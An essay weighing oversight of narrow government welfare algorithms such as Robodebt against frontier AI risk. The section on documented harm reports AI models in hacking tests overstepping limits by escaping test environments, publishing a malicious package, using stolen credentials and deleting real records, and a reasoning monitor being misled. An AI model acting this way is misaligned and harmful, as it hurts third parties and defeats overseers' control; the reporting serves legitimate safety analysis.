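# Overseeing many narrow government AI systems instead of one frontier model

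## How welfare and identity systems use automated decisions

Governments use software to verify people's identities, decide whether they qualify for benefits, set benefit amounts, and flag payments for officials to review. Most of this software consists of narrow systems, each of which does one task in one programme, such as scoring claims for fraud risk. A narrow system may be a fixed rule, a comparison of two databases, or a model trained on past cases. Much AI safety policy instead concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. People disagree about whether the many narrow systems are the larger risk in state use of AI.

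Governments automate decisions partly to stop losing money. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays around 24.3 million people, estimates in *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) that it overpaid £9.9 billion in the financial year ending 2026, or 3.2% of its spending. Fraud accounted for 2.2 percentage points, claimants' honest mistakes for 0.6 and officials' mistakes for 0.4. The department is also under pressure from its auditor, which qualified its accounts over such losses for the 37th year in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office's *Payment Integrity* (2026) adds up federal agencies' estimates of their improper payments for fiscal 2025 to about $186 billion. That total includes payments with too little paperwork to show whether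 they were correct, so not all of it is loss, as the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget points out in *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025*. Governments also automate because they are short of staff time. In October 2025 about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged care assessment, for an average of 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. Software can also pay people sooner, or keep paying them without new forms, when the state already holds the facts it needs.

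### One claim, from application to debt recovery

Suppose a woman loses her job and applies for a benefit that depends on her income. She will probably start with an identity check. Software compares something she provides, such as a document number, a photograph of her face or a fingerprint, with a record the state holds, and reports whether they match. If the check fails, her claim may stop before anyone looks at her income.

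The next step is the eligibility rule, which is law written as code. For example, the system pays a household if its income is below one limit and its savings are below another. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit, has conditions on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Peru's SISFOH system uses household data to assign a poverty class, which determines eligibility, according to the London School of Economics' *How algorithms shape who the state sees*. Legislators change such rules often, and each change requires new code. From 2027, many adults on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, must report work or show that they are exempt. The requirement will apply in 43 states, counting the District of Columbia, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid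 Work Reporting Requirements* (2026). State governments had spent months preparing their computer systems when the detailed federal rules upset their plans, health experts and advocates said in *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026).

Some programmes award care instead of cash and use a formula to set the amount. In Australia, an assessor interviews an older person at home and enters answers about mobility, cognition and daily living into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool converts the answers into scores, then applies rules that place the person in one of eight funding levels, as the policy lecturer Laura Davy explains in Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. Germany's care allowance rests on a form that rates independence in daily activities on a four-point scale. *Representation Fidelity* (2026), a paper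 on auditing such decisions, gives the German form as an example of a poor fit because it has no proper place for a condition that comes and goes. The scores can therefore misdescribe the person even when the formula adds them correctly.

Once payments begin, the agency can run a data match. The software finds the same person in two databases, usually by an identity number or by name and date of birth, compares a field such as income, and flags people whose records disagree. Records can disagree because the software has linked two different people, because one record is out of date, or because both are accurate but mean different things. In Serbia, a charity paid 20,000 dinars into a woman's account towards her daughter's funeral. The Social Card registry treated the gift as income, and she lost her social assistance. The European AI & Society Fund, which finances advocacy groups, retells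 this case from an Amnesty International investigation in *AI & Social Welfare* (2025). Data matches can also help claimants. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Accessing SNAP Data Can Reduce Coverage Losses and Administrative Burdens* recommends using food benefit records to keep eligible people on Medicaid when its work rules take effect.

A welfare agency cannot review every claim it is paying, so it uses risk scores to choose which ones to check. Analysts fit a model to past claims that investigators have judged, then use it to score current claims, and staff review the highest-scoring claims first. Because the training data includes only claims that someone chose to investigate, a habit of investigating one kind of household can carry over into the scores. Rotterdam's model used age, gender, relationship status and whether a person had children. In France, a score ranks nearly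 half the population every year, according to the European AI & Society Fund.

If the review goes against the claimant, the agency may calculate a debt and recover it, often by deducting it from later payments. In the financial year ending 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions counted recoveries of £0.6 billion in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, £0.4 billion in Housing Benefit and £0.2 billion in everything else. This stage can also run without staff. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent out its notices with no human involvement in individual cases.

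An adverse decision is a refusal, cut, suspension, debt or fraud finding against a claimant, and software can contribute to any of these. Two common safeguards are human review, in which an official checks a system's output before it takes effect, and appeal, in which the claimant formally challenges the decision afterwards, within the agency or before a tribunal or court.

### Why fixed rules belong in the discussion

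Several of these systems involve no machine learning. Australia's health department insists that its care tool is a rules-based algorithm, not AI. Davy argues that this distinction doesn't matter, because the problem is whether people can see how the tool works, whether professionals can use judgement, and whether anyone answers for the result. That seems right for the claimant, who loses the same money whether a trained model or a fixed rule stopped the payment.

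Coding a rule also changes who has discretion. A caseworker can soften a rule for one family, while a coded rule stays as it is until someone redesigns the system. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, draws this point from earlier research on how computerisation moves decisions from front-line staff to system designers. The care tool shows it plainly. Australian law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in October 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). (The Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies.)

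An automated rule can also stop matching the law when the law changes. In 2022 Australia's parliament gave officials more discretion over cutting off job seekers' payments. The agencies did not update their software, and it wrongly stopped payments for over two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The system did not use machine learning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) calls on agencies to keep automated decisions in line with the law and to keep testing them.

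Including systems that apply fixed rules has a drawback, because their failures are evidence about automated administration but provide little evidence about machine learning. The remedies also differ. An outsider who has the text of a rule can work through a case by hand and find the mistake, whereas a trained model's errors usually show up only across many cases. But outsiders can easily check a simple rule only if the agency publishes it. The Ombudsman called the care tool a "technological black box". The department released information about its classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but it was still unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

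### How narrow systems differ from a frontier model

The most obvious difference between an eligibility rule and a frontier model is the range of inputs and outputs. An eligibility rule takes a fixed set of fields and returns one of a few answers, so a tester can at least list the possible answers. A frontier model takes almost any text and may produce a letter, a computer program or medical advice. Nobody can list its outputs in advance, so its developers have to test a sample of its behaviour and hope it is representative.

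A handful of companies train frontier models, while agencies' own analysts or contractors build narrow systems. These contracts can be very large. In *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems*, Liss and Pradhan (2026) describe companies, including Deloitte, that receive billions in public money for the computer systems that determine Medicaid eligibility.

A few frontier models run as many identical copies, so a flaw in one model can appear everywhere it is used at once. There are hundreds of narrow systems, and each typically runs in one programme in one place. A mistake in one normally stays there, unless the systems share a supplier or a data source. The drawback is that overseers have to learn each system separately.

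Both frontier models and government systems are difficult for outsiders to inspect. The developer of a frontier model largely decides which outsiders may examine it. State auditors, ombudsmen and courts can in principle examine a government system, but the person affected may see only a letter. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) observes that the notice a county sends is often the only publicly visible reason for a SNAP decision. In Spain, journalists at Civio spent six years investigating BOSCO, the software that checks applications for help with energy bills. The Supreme Court granted them access to its source code only in 2025.

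### False positives, base rates and precision

When a system flags a claim, the chance that the claim is actually wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are wrong.

Take 1,000,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. The system catches 80% of the wrong claims and also flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
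| Correct claims | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 65,000 | 935,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system flags 65,000 people, of whom 49,000 did nothing wrong. These 49,000 are false positives, which are eligible or honest people flagged as ineligible or fraudulent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually ineligible or fraudulent, here 16,000 out of 65,000, or about 25%. The system sorts 94.7% of all claims correctly, but that figure is of very little use because a system that flagged nobody would score 98%.

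With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of wrong claims caught and *f* for the share of correct claims flagged, the general formula is:

precision = (*b* × *c*) ÷ (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Real base rates vary widely. The Department for Work and Pensions found overpayments on 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims, 3 in 100 claims for Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit) and 2 in 100 State Pension claims. The same imaginary system, which flags 80% of overpaid claims and 5% of correct ones, would have a precision of about 81%, 33% and 25% respectively. No real system would keep those two rates unchanged across three such different benefits, but lower base rates still reduce precision, so a tool that does well in one programme may do badly in another with no change to the code.

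Precision also depends heavily on what counts as wrong. The 21 in 100 figure includes claims where the claimant or the department made an honest mistake. Only 7% of Universal Credit reviews found that the person did not qualify at all. With that as the base rate, precision falls to roughly 55%. An agency's reported "hits" are therefore hard to interpret unless it says which definition it used.

The table also contains 4,000 wrong claims that the system missed. An agency that investigates only flagged claims will never count them. The department instead gets its base rates from a specialist team that checks a sample of claims.

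An exclusion error occurs when an eligible person does not receive a benefit. A false positive leads to one only if the agency withholds payment from the person it wrongly flagged. If the agency suspends payment on every flag, all 49,000 honest people flagged go without, at least for a while. If officials check each flag first and clear nine in ten of the honest claimants, 4,900 go without. In a comparison of six American systems, Dedyaev treats this choice about whether the state or the claimant bears the burden of a false positive as the decisive feature, though six cases can more easily suggest that conclusion than establish it. Exclusion errors also occur without a flag, when an eligible person fails an identity check or gives up on a form. Fraud statistics are a poor way to find these people because they start from a sample of existing claims.

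### What each kind of evidence can show

Australia's care tool shows how hard it is to learn whether a system works. By late March 2026, about 800 people had formally asked for a review of their assessments. That number justifies an investigation, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because many people with wrong results never complain and some who complain have correct ones. Appeal records generally have this weakness, although they are useful for learning what kinds of mistakes occur and whether the agency corrects them. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions. The Ombudsman's own investigation did not test whether the clinical results were correct.

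Official inquiries can obtain internal papers and question the people responsible, so they are the best source on how a failure happened. But they study disasters, so they cannot show how common disasters are. An audit, an examination by someone outside the team that runs the system, can also cover ordinary programmes, but it describes one point in time and relies on the agency's records. Court rulings settle what the law requires in a particular dispute, and sometimes little more. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argues that the 2020 Dutch judgment against SyRI, a welfare fraud detection system, contains little about such systems in general.

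Researchers need access to a model to measure its errors directly. They can then run cases through it and compare how often it flags people in different groups, though the results apply only to that model and data set. Field trials, which compare places or people with and without a system, provide the strongest evidence on whether it causes eligible people to lose benefits. Laboratory experiments can isolate how officials respond to a machine's advice, but under conditions that differ from those in a working office with a backlog. Registers, the published lists of the systems a government uses, show that a system exists and perhaps who supplied it, but seldom how well it works. Finding that out requires monitoring, which is the continuous measurement of errors and effects while the system is in use. Researchers can use arguments from principle to decide which of these things are worth measuring,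 but not to estimate them.

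## The argument that many small systems carry more risk than one frontier model

The case for overseeing narrow systems first has four premises. Governments already use these systems to decide on payments to millions of people. Investigators have documented the harm these systems cause when they fail. The people harmed tend to have the least money to fall back on. And regulators who look for danger by measuring a model's capability, or the computing power used to train it, will miss a benefits calculator. A government worried about its own use of AI should therefore oversee its hundreds of small systems before turning to a frontier model.

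Each premise is at least partly true. But "more risk" is a comparison, and the premises mostly describe one side of it.

### How many people each kind of system reaches

The numbers behind the first premise are large, but frontier models reach more people. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions alone pays about 24 million people, and a French risk score ranks nearly half the population every year. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The argument therefore gets its support from claimants' lack of choice rather than from the number of people affected. A chatbot user can ignore a bad answer, but a claimant whose benefit stops has to manage without the money until an official restores it.

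In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a more general reason to look at how organisations use AI. They argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products each move at their own speed. A new method changes little until organisations have built it into their work, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They expect people and organisations to stay in control during that time, as they did with electricity and the internet. They present this as a worldview and don't try to answer every objection. They also don't claim that welfare software is more dangerous than frontier models. But if harm mostly comes through adoption, systems that agencies adopted years ago are an obvious place to look for it.

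### Documented harm on both sides

The evidence against narrow systems includes Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, although Robodebt used a fixed calculation and no machine learning.

For years, those who saw the frontier model as the greater risk could answer such cases with little except forecasts, and the forecasters disagreed. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded that some experts thought severe risks were decades away, while others expected them within a few years.

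On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and cooperating with each other in the run-up to the attack, and that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

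Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched its own records. Its 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

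Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access.

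The damage was far smaller than in either welfare scandal, but the incidents still weaken the second premise, because they show that a capable model pursuing a narrow task can harm strangers, and Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They also pose a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because Anthropic's four cases happened in its own tests, where slow adoption did not protect anyone.

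Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that ordinary computer security would have been enough. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Whether ordinary precautions will keep working as models improve remains in dispute, and Anthropic's follow-up tests had mixed results. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that checks the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated, a problem that an auditor checking an eligibility rule does not face.

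Anthropic had an advantage over a government because its records were in one place. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further incidents as serious as the four. A government with hundreds of narrow systems would struggle to run a similar search because different agencies and contractors hold the records in different forms. For this reason alone, there is probably more undiscovered harm in welfare systems.

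### Who can absorb a mistake

A lost payment harms a poor household more than a comfortable one. Economists often represent this with a logarithmic scale, on which the harm depends only on the share of income lost. If a household loses £300 from a monthly income of £1,000, the harm is ln(1,000 ÷ 700), or about 0.36; if its income is £5,000, the harm is ln(5,000 ÷ 4,700), or about 0.06. The same mistake therefore does nearly six times as much damage to the poorer household. The scale probably understates the difference, since it leaves out what happens when a family misses its rent.

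Claimants may also find it hard to explain how a system has hurt them. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, compare large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a mistake to see the models as self-motivated agents in the making. Markets, bureaucracies and models all reduce a complicated world to summaries that people can act on. Every such summary discards information, and the choice of what to discard helps some people and hurts others. Their example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Broad grades let buyers purchase grain without inspecting it, but also let grain elevator owners mix just enough good grain into poor grain to sell it all at a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated and had difficulty showing how. Farrell and Shalizi are writing about language models, but the description also fits Australia's aged care tool, which reduces an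 interview about someone's daily life to one of eight funding levels.

The third premise applies to frontier disasters too. If a cyberattack stopped benefit payments for a month, people without savings would suffer most. Giving extra weight to poverty therefore raises the estimated harm from both the narrow systems and the frontier model, and it isn't obvious by how much for each. The premise works better as a claim about responsibility. When an agency wrongly cuts a payment, the state itself harms someone it legally owes money, and it arguably has a stronger duty to prevent that than to prevent harm by a private company's product. Someone could accept this and still think the frontier risk is larger.

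### Why a compute threshold misses narrow systems

The European Union's AI Act is an example of oversight by capability. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example after an alert from a scientific panel.

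Training compute is a crude measure, but it has advantages for regulators. Kembery's *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists three: more compute has generally produced more capable models, few companies can afford very large amounts, and regulators can use it to identify a model before its release. Compute also depends on chips and data centres, which are hard to hide.

A rough calculation puts a welfare system far below the threshold. Training a model takes about six operations for each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each piece of data it processes. A language model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of training text therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a little under the threshold. If analysts train a fraud risk score with 300 parameters by running through 100,000 past claims 100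 times, it takes 6 × 300 × 100,000 × 100, or 1.8 × 10¹⁰ operations. The threshold is more than 500 trillion times higher than that, and a fixed rule requires no training.

Dangerous language models can also fall below regulators' limits on computing power. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined test results for more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated the computing power needed to repeat known campaigns of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar abuse with models of under 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for all of them. Regulators can't fix this simply by lowering their limits. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customer calls takes more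 computing power than the abuse does, so a limit strict enough to stop the abuse would also stop the ordinary work.

Puri's estimates concern computing power, and he accepts that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out every campaign. His paper also supports the four-premise argument less than its title suggests. A small language model that a criminal runs at home and a data match in a benefits agency share almost nothing except that the compute threshold applies to neither. If frontier abilities reach small models within a year or two, testing frontier models is a good way to find out what small ones will soon be able to do.

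The threshold has problems even for frontier models. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. Training compute may therefore be a weaker measure of capability than it once was.

The same Act does, however, cover some narrow systems. Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk when public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for benefits, however little compute their training took. The larger gap concerns software without machine learning. The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it. General administrative law still applies to such a scheme, as do the powers of auditors and ombudsmen. The fourth premise is therefore right about compute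 thresholds but too strong as a description of oversight in general.

### Why some people put frontier risk first

The main reason is that some disasters would be permanent. A government can repay a benefit that it wrongly stopped, although it cannot undo an eviction or a death. If people lost control of AI altogether, there might be nobody able to correct the mistake. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as a defender of the conventional view. Ord describes an existential catastrophe as the single decisive moment at which humanity failed. Governments improve their benefits systems partly by learning from failures, which they could not do after an existential catastrophe.

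This also affects how long it makes sense to wait for proof. Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities are improving quickly while evidence about the risks comes in slowly, so policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that the summer's incidents and an apparent acceleration in AI progress have convinced a number of researchers and company leaders that AI development should slow down soon. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Cotra takes the risk of losing control seriously, but she calls the science of it "nascent" at best. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and she thinks it is hard to set a confident upper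 bound on the risk even for the next few months.

Outside reviews of Anthropic support her on this. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk low that its models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims or use methods their developers did not intend. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a response by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.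 Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered the danger that AI systems speed up AI research itself. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public cannot easily check this judgement because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

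Someone who puts frontier risk first might say that the word "low" offers little comfort, because it depends on the models being too weak to do great damage. On this view, that reason gets weaker with every new model, whereas a benefits calculator will be no more capable next year than it is today.

Some critics regard this line of thought as a distraction. Farrell and Shalizi complain that speculation about superhuman AI is more likely to lead clever people astray than to guide public action. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose harms, such as inequality, would resemble those of earlier technologies.

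There is little evidence on whether frontier safety draws attention away from present harms. In the critics' favour, the *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope in 2026 to risks at the frontier, dropping bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered. But its stated aim is to complement other bodies that deal with those subjects, including a scientific panel at the United Nations. The two camps also overlap, since Kapoor and Kasirzadeh belong to the report's writing group and Narayanan is a senior adviser to it. Ministers have limited time, so frontier risk may well push benefits systems off their agendas, but it is less clear that it takes money or staff from the people who audit benefits.

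### Comparing the expected harm

The comparison can be written as a sum, using invented inputs. Suppose a government runs 500 narrow systems, each system makes 50,000 decisions a year, and 2% of the decisions are wrong:

500 × 50,000 × 0.02 = 500,000 wrong decisions a year

Now suppose that a frontier disaster would do as much harm as 100 million of these wrong decisions. If *p* is the probability of the disaster in any one year, its expected harm is *p* × 100 million. The two expected harms are equal when

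*p* = 500,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.5%

The frontier model carries more risk if the yearly probability is above 0.5%, and the narrow systems carry more if it is below. Nobody can measure this probability well enough to tell which is the case. Working only from Anthropic's own report, Jurkovic and colleagues could only offer a best guess that the risk from misalignment was low, and one reader could easily take "low" to mean 0.1% while another takes it to mean 2%. The narrow systems carry five times as much expected harm as the frontier model at 0.1%, but the frontier model carries four times as much as the narrow systems at 2%.

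The size of the disaster matters just as much. If an average wrong decision costs a claimant $1,000, the disaster in the example costs $100 billion. A very severe cyberattack might do that much damage, but human extinction would be far worse. If a life is worth $10 million, one death equals 10,000 wrong decisions, and eight billion deaths equal 80 trillion.

| Harm done by the disaster, in wrong decisions | Yearly probability at which the expected harms are equal |
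|---|---|
| 10 million | 5% |
| 100 million | 0.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.05% |
| 80 trillion (extinction) | about 1 in 160 million |

The last row shows why people who take extinction seriously are rarely moved by figures on benefit errors. It also shows that the method is weak when the imagined disaster is very large. The result then depends almost entirely on a guess about probability, because nobody can tell a yearly chance of 1 in 160 million from one a hundred times smaller.

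The estimate of harm from wrong decisions is also less certain than it looks. Some wrong decisions pay people too much. If half do, only 250,000 go against the claimant, and the break-even probability falls to 0.25%. An error that an official corrects within a week also does much less harm than one that leads to eviction. An agency could at least estimate how common each kind of error is by checking a sample of its decisions.

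### Whether small harms can build up into a catastrophe

The sum simply adds up the harm from narrow systems each year. Kasirzadeh argues that this can be a mistake, because a catastrophe could happen gradually as well as suddenly, with smaller harms that people usually file under ethics or social policy building up until they pass a critical threshold. If that is right, someone who cares only about existential risk still has a reason to care about wrongful benefit cuts.

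Harm builds up only if AI systems cause it faster than people repair it. Suppose a government makes *h* wrong decisions a year and corrects a fraction *r* of the outstanding ones each year. The number outstanding settles at *h* ÷ *r*. With 500,000 new errors a year, that is 1 million if the government corrects half of them annually and 10 million if it corrects 5%. If it corrects none, the total grows for as long as the systems run. How much harm builds up therefore depends heavily on whether people can get mistakes reversed.

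Even a growing total doesn't amount to a catastrophe unless there is a threshold, and this is the weakest part of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis when it is applied to welfare. Enough wrongful debts might convince people that dealing with the state is pointless, so that they stop claiming benefits or paying taxes. It is hard to say how many that would take, and benefit errors alone seem unlikely to be enough.

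Administrative errors have caused catastrophe without computers. Farrell and Shalizi mention Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated harvests. The central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The local errors were so deadly because they were all in the same direction and a single authority acted on them.

The total number of errors across separate welfare systems may change little from year to year. Suppose error rates in the 500 systems average 2% but vary independently, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, or 1,000 decisions per system. The standard deviation of the total is then 1,000 × √500, or about 22,400 decisions, so in most years the total would stay within 45,000 of the expected 500,000. That is a great deal of harm, but it is steady enough that a government could budget for finding and repairing it. The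 calculation fails if the systems share a supplier or a data source, since their errors could then rise together.

### What an extra unit of oversight buys

When a government decides where to put its next auditor or its next million pounds, it needs to know how much harm the extra effort would prevent in each place, rather than whether the small systems carry more total risk than the frontier model.

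Suppose a budget would pay for close monitoring of 50 of the 500 systems, and that this would cut the error rate of those 50 from 2% to 1.5%. That would prevent 50 × 50,000 × 0.005, or 12,500, wrong decisions a year. If a frontier disaster is as bad as 100 million wrong decisions, the same money would do as much good there by reducing the yearly probability of disaster by 0.0125 percentage points, for example from 0.5% to 0.4875%. These numbers are invented too, but they show that spending on the larger risk does not always do more good. If frontier risk is greater but hard to reduce, the money may do more good in the benefits agency. If one cheap precaution would remove a large part of the frontier risk, the money may do more good there, even if the total frontier risk is small.

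An agency could check whether its spending had worked by sampling decisions before and after. At the frontier, nobody could detect a fall from 0.5% to 0.4875%, which is a reason to spend some of the frontier money on better measurement. People who disagree about almost everything else come close to agreeing on this. Cotra wants companies to make their evidence about risk public, because nobody can develop safety standards without it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

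Some frontier precautions are worth taking before the measurement improves. Cutting a test environment off from the internet is a small burden compared with the harm a model can do once it gets out. An agency likewise doesn't need to know its exact error rate before it stops suspending payments based on flags that no one has checked.

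## Four large welfare failures in official inquiries and lawsuits

Agencies in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Arkansas used narrow systems in ways that took money or care from large numbers of people who had done nothing wrong. Courts or official inquiries later examined all four cases. The Dutch tax authority used a risk score that learned from past cases, while the other three systems applied fixed calculations.

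### Robodebt

For years before Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services compared its benefit records with tax records. Compliance officers investigated only the roughly 20,000 mismatches a year that looked most serious. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the mismatch, required the employer to provide exact pay details. The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the inquiry's overview of this process and the scheme that replaced it.

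Robodebt dropped most of those steps. From July 2015 the department compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with what the recipient had declared. If the two disagreed, the department asked the recipient to explain, and from 2016 it expected the explanation online. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided the income evenly across the fortnights in the period. Entitlement depends on income in each fortnight, so the software recorded an overpayment wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit. The department could add a 10% penalty. It recovered the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or through debt collectors.

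Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit, correctly declaring no income. The software divides the A$26,000 on her tax record by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. To calculate the resulting debt, assume simplified rules under which the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would entitle her to 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or A$100.

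| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | not claimed | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment is A$5,850, and the penalty raises it to A$6,435. She owes nothing.

Averaging understates her income while she is working by as much as it overstates it while she is on benefit. The two errors don't cancel out in the debt, because she received no benefit while she was working. The debt also depends on the employment dates her employer reports, which she does not control. If her employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, the software would have averaged her pay over those 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers were allowed to report the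 whole financial year instead.

Averaging is harmless for someone with a steady income all year, but many people claim benefits because their income has just changed. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, at the start of the 2015–16 financial year. Around 500,000 more joined during the year and 325,000 left, according to The Conversation. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The department had been sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of cases its officers had previously investigated in a year.

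In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) wrote that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

Many people noticed the mistake. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. By the end of 2016 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the main body representing welfare charities had written to the minister to explain the error. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set debts aside because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Human Services corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the decisions, which was easier because the tribunal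 did not publish its rulings at that level. In August 2018 a private law firm gave Social Services a draft opinion that the method was not permissible, and the department left it in draft.

Two recipients ended the scheme by going to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings. But it also consulted the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, who advised that an average could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, and on 19 November 2019 announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

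The government later refunded about A$746 million and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. A class action brought a further A$112 million in 2021. In June 2026 another Federal Court judge approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Of that, A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

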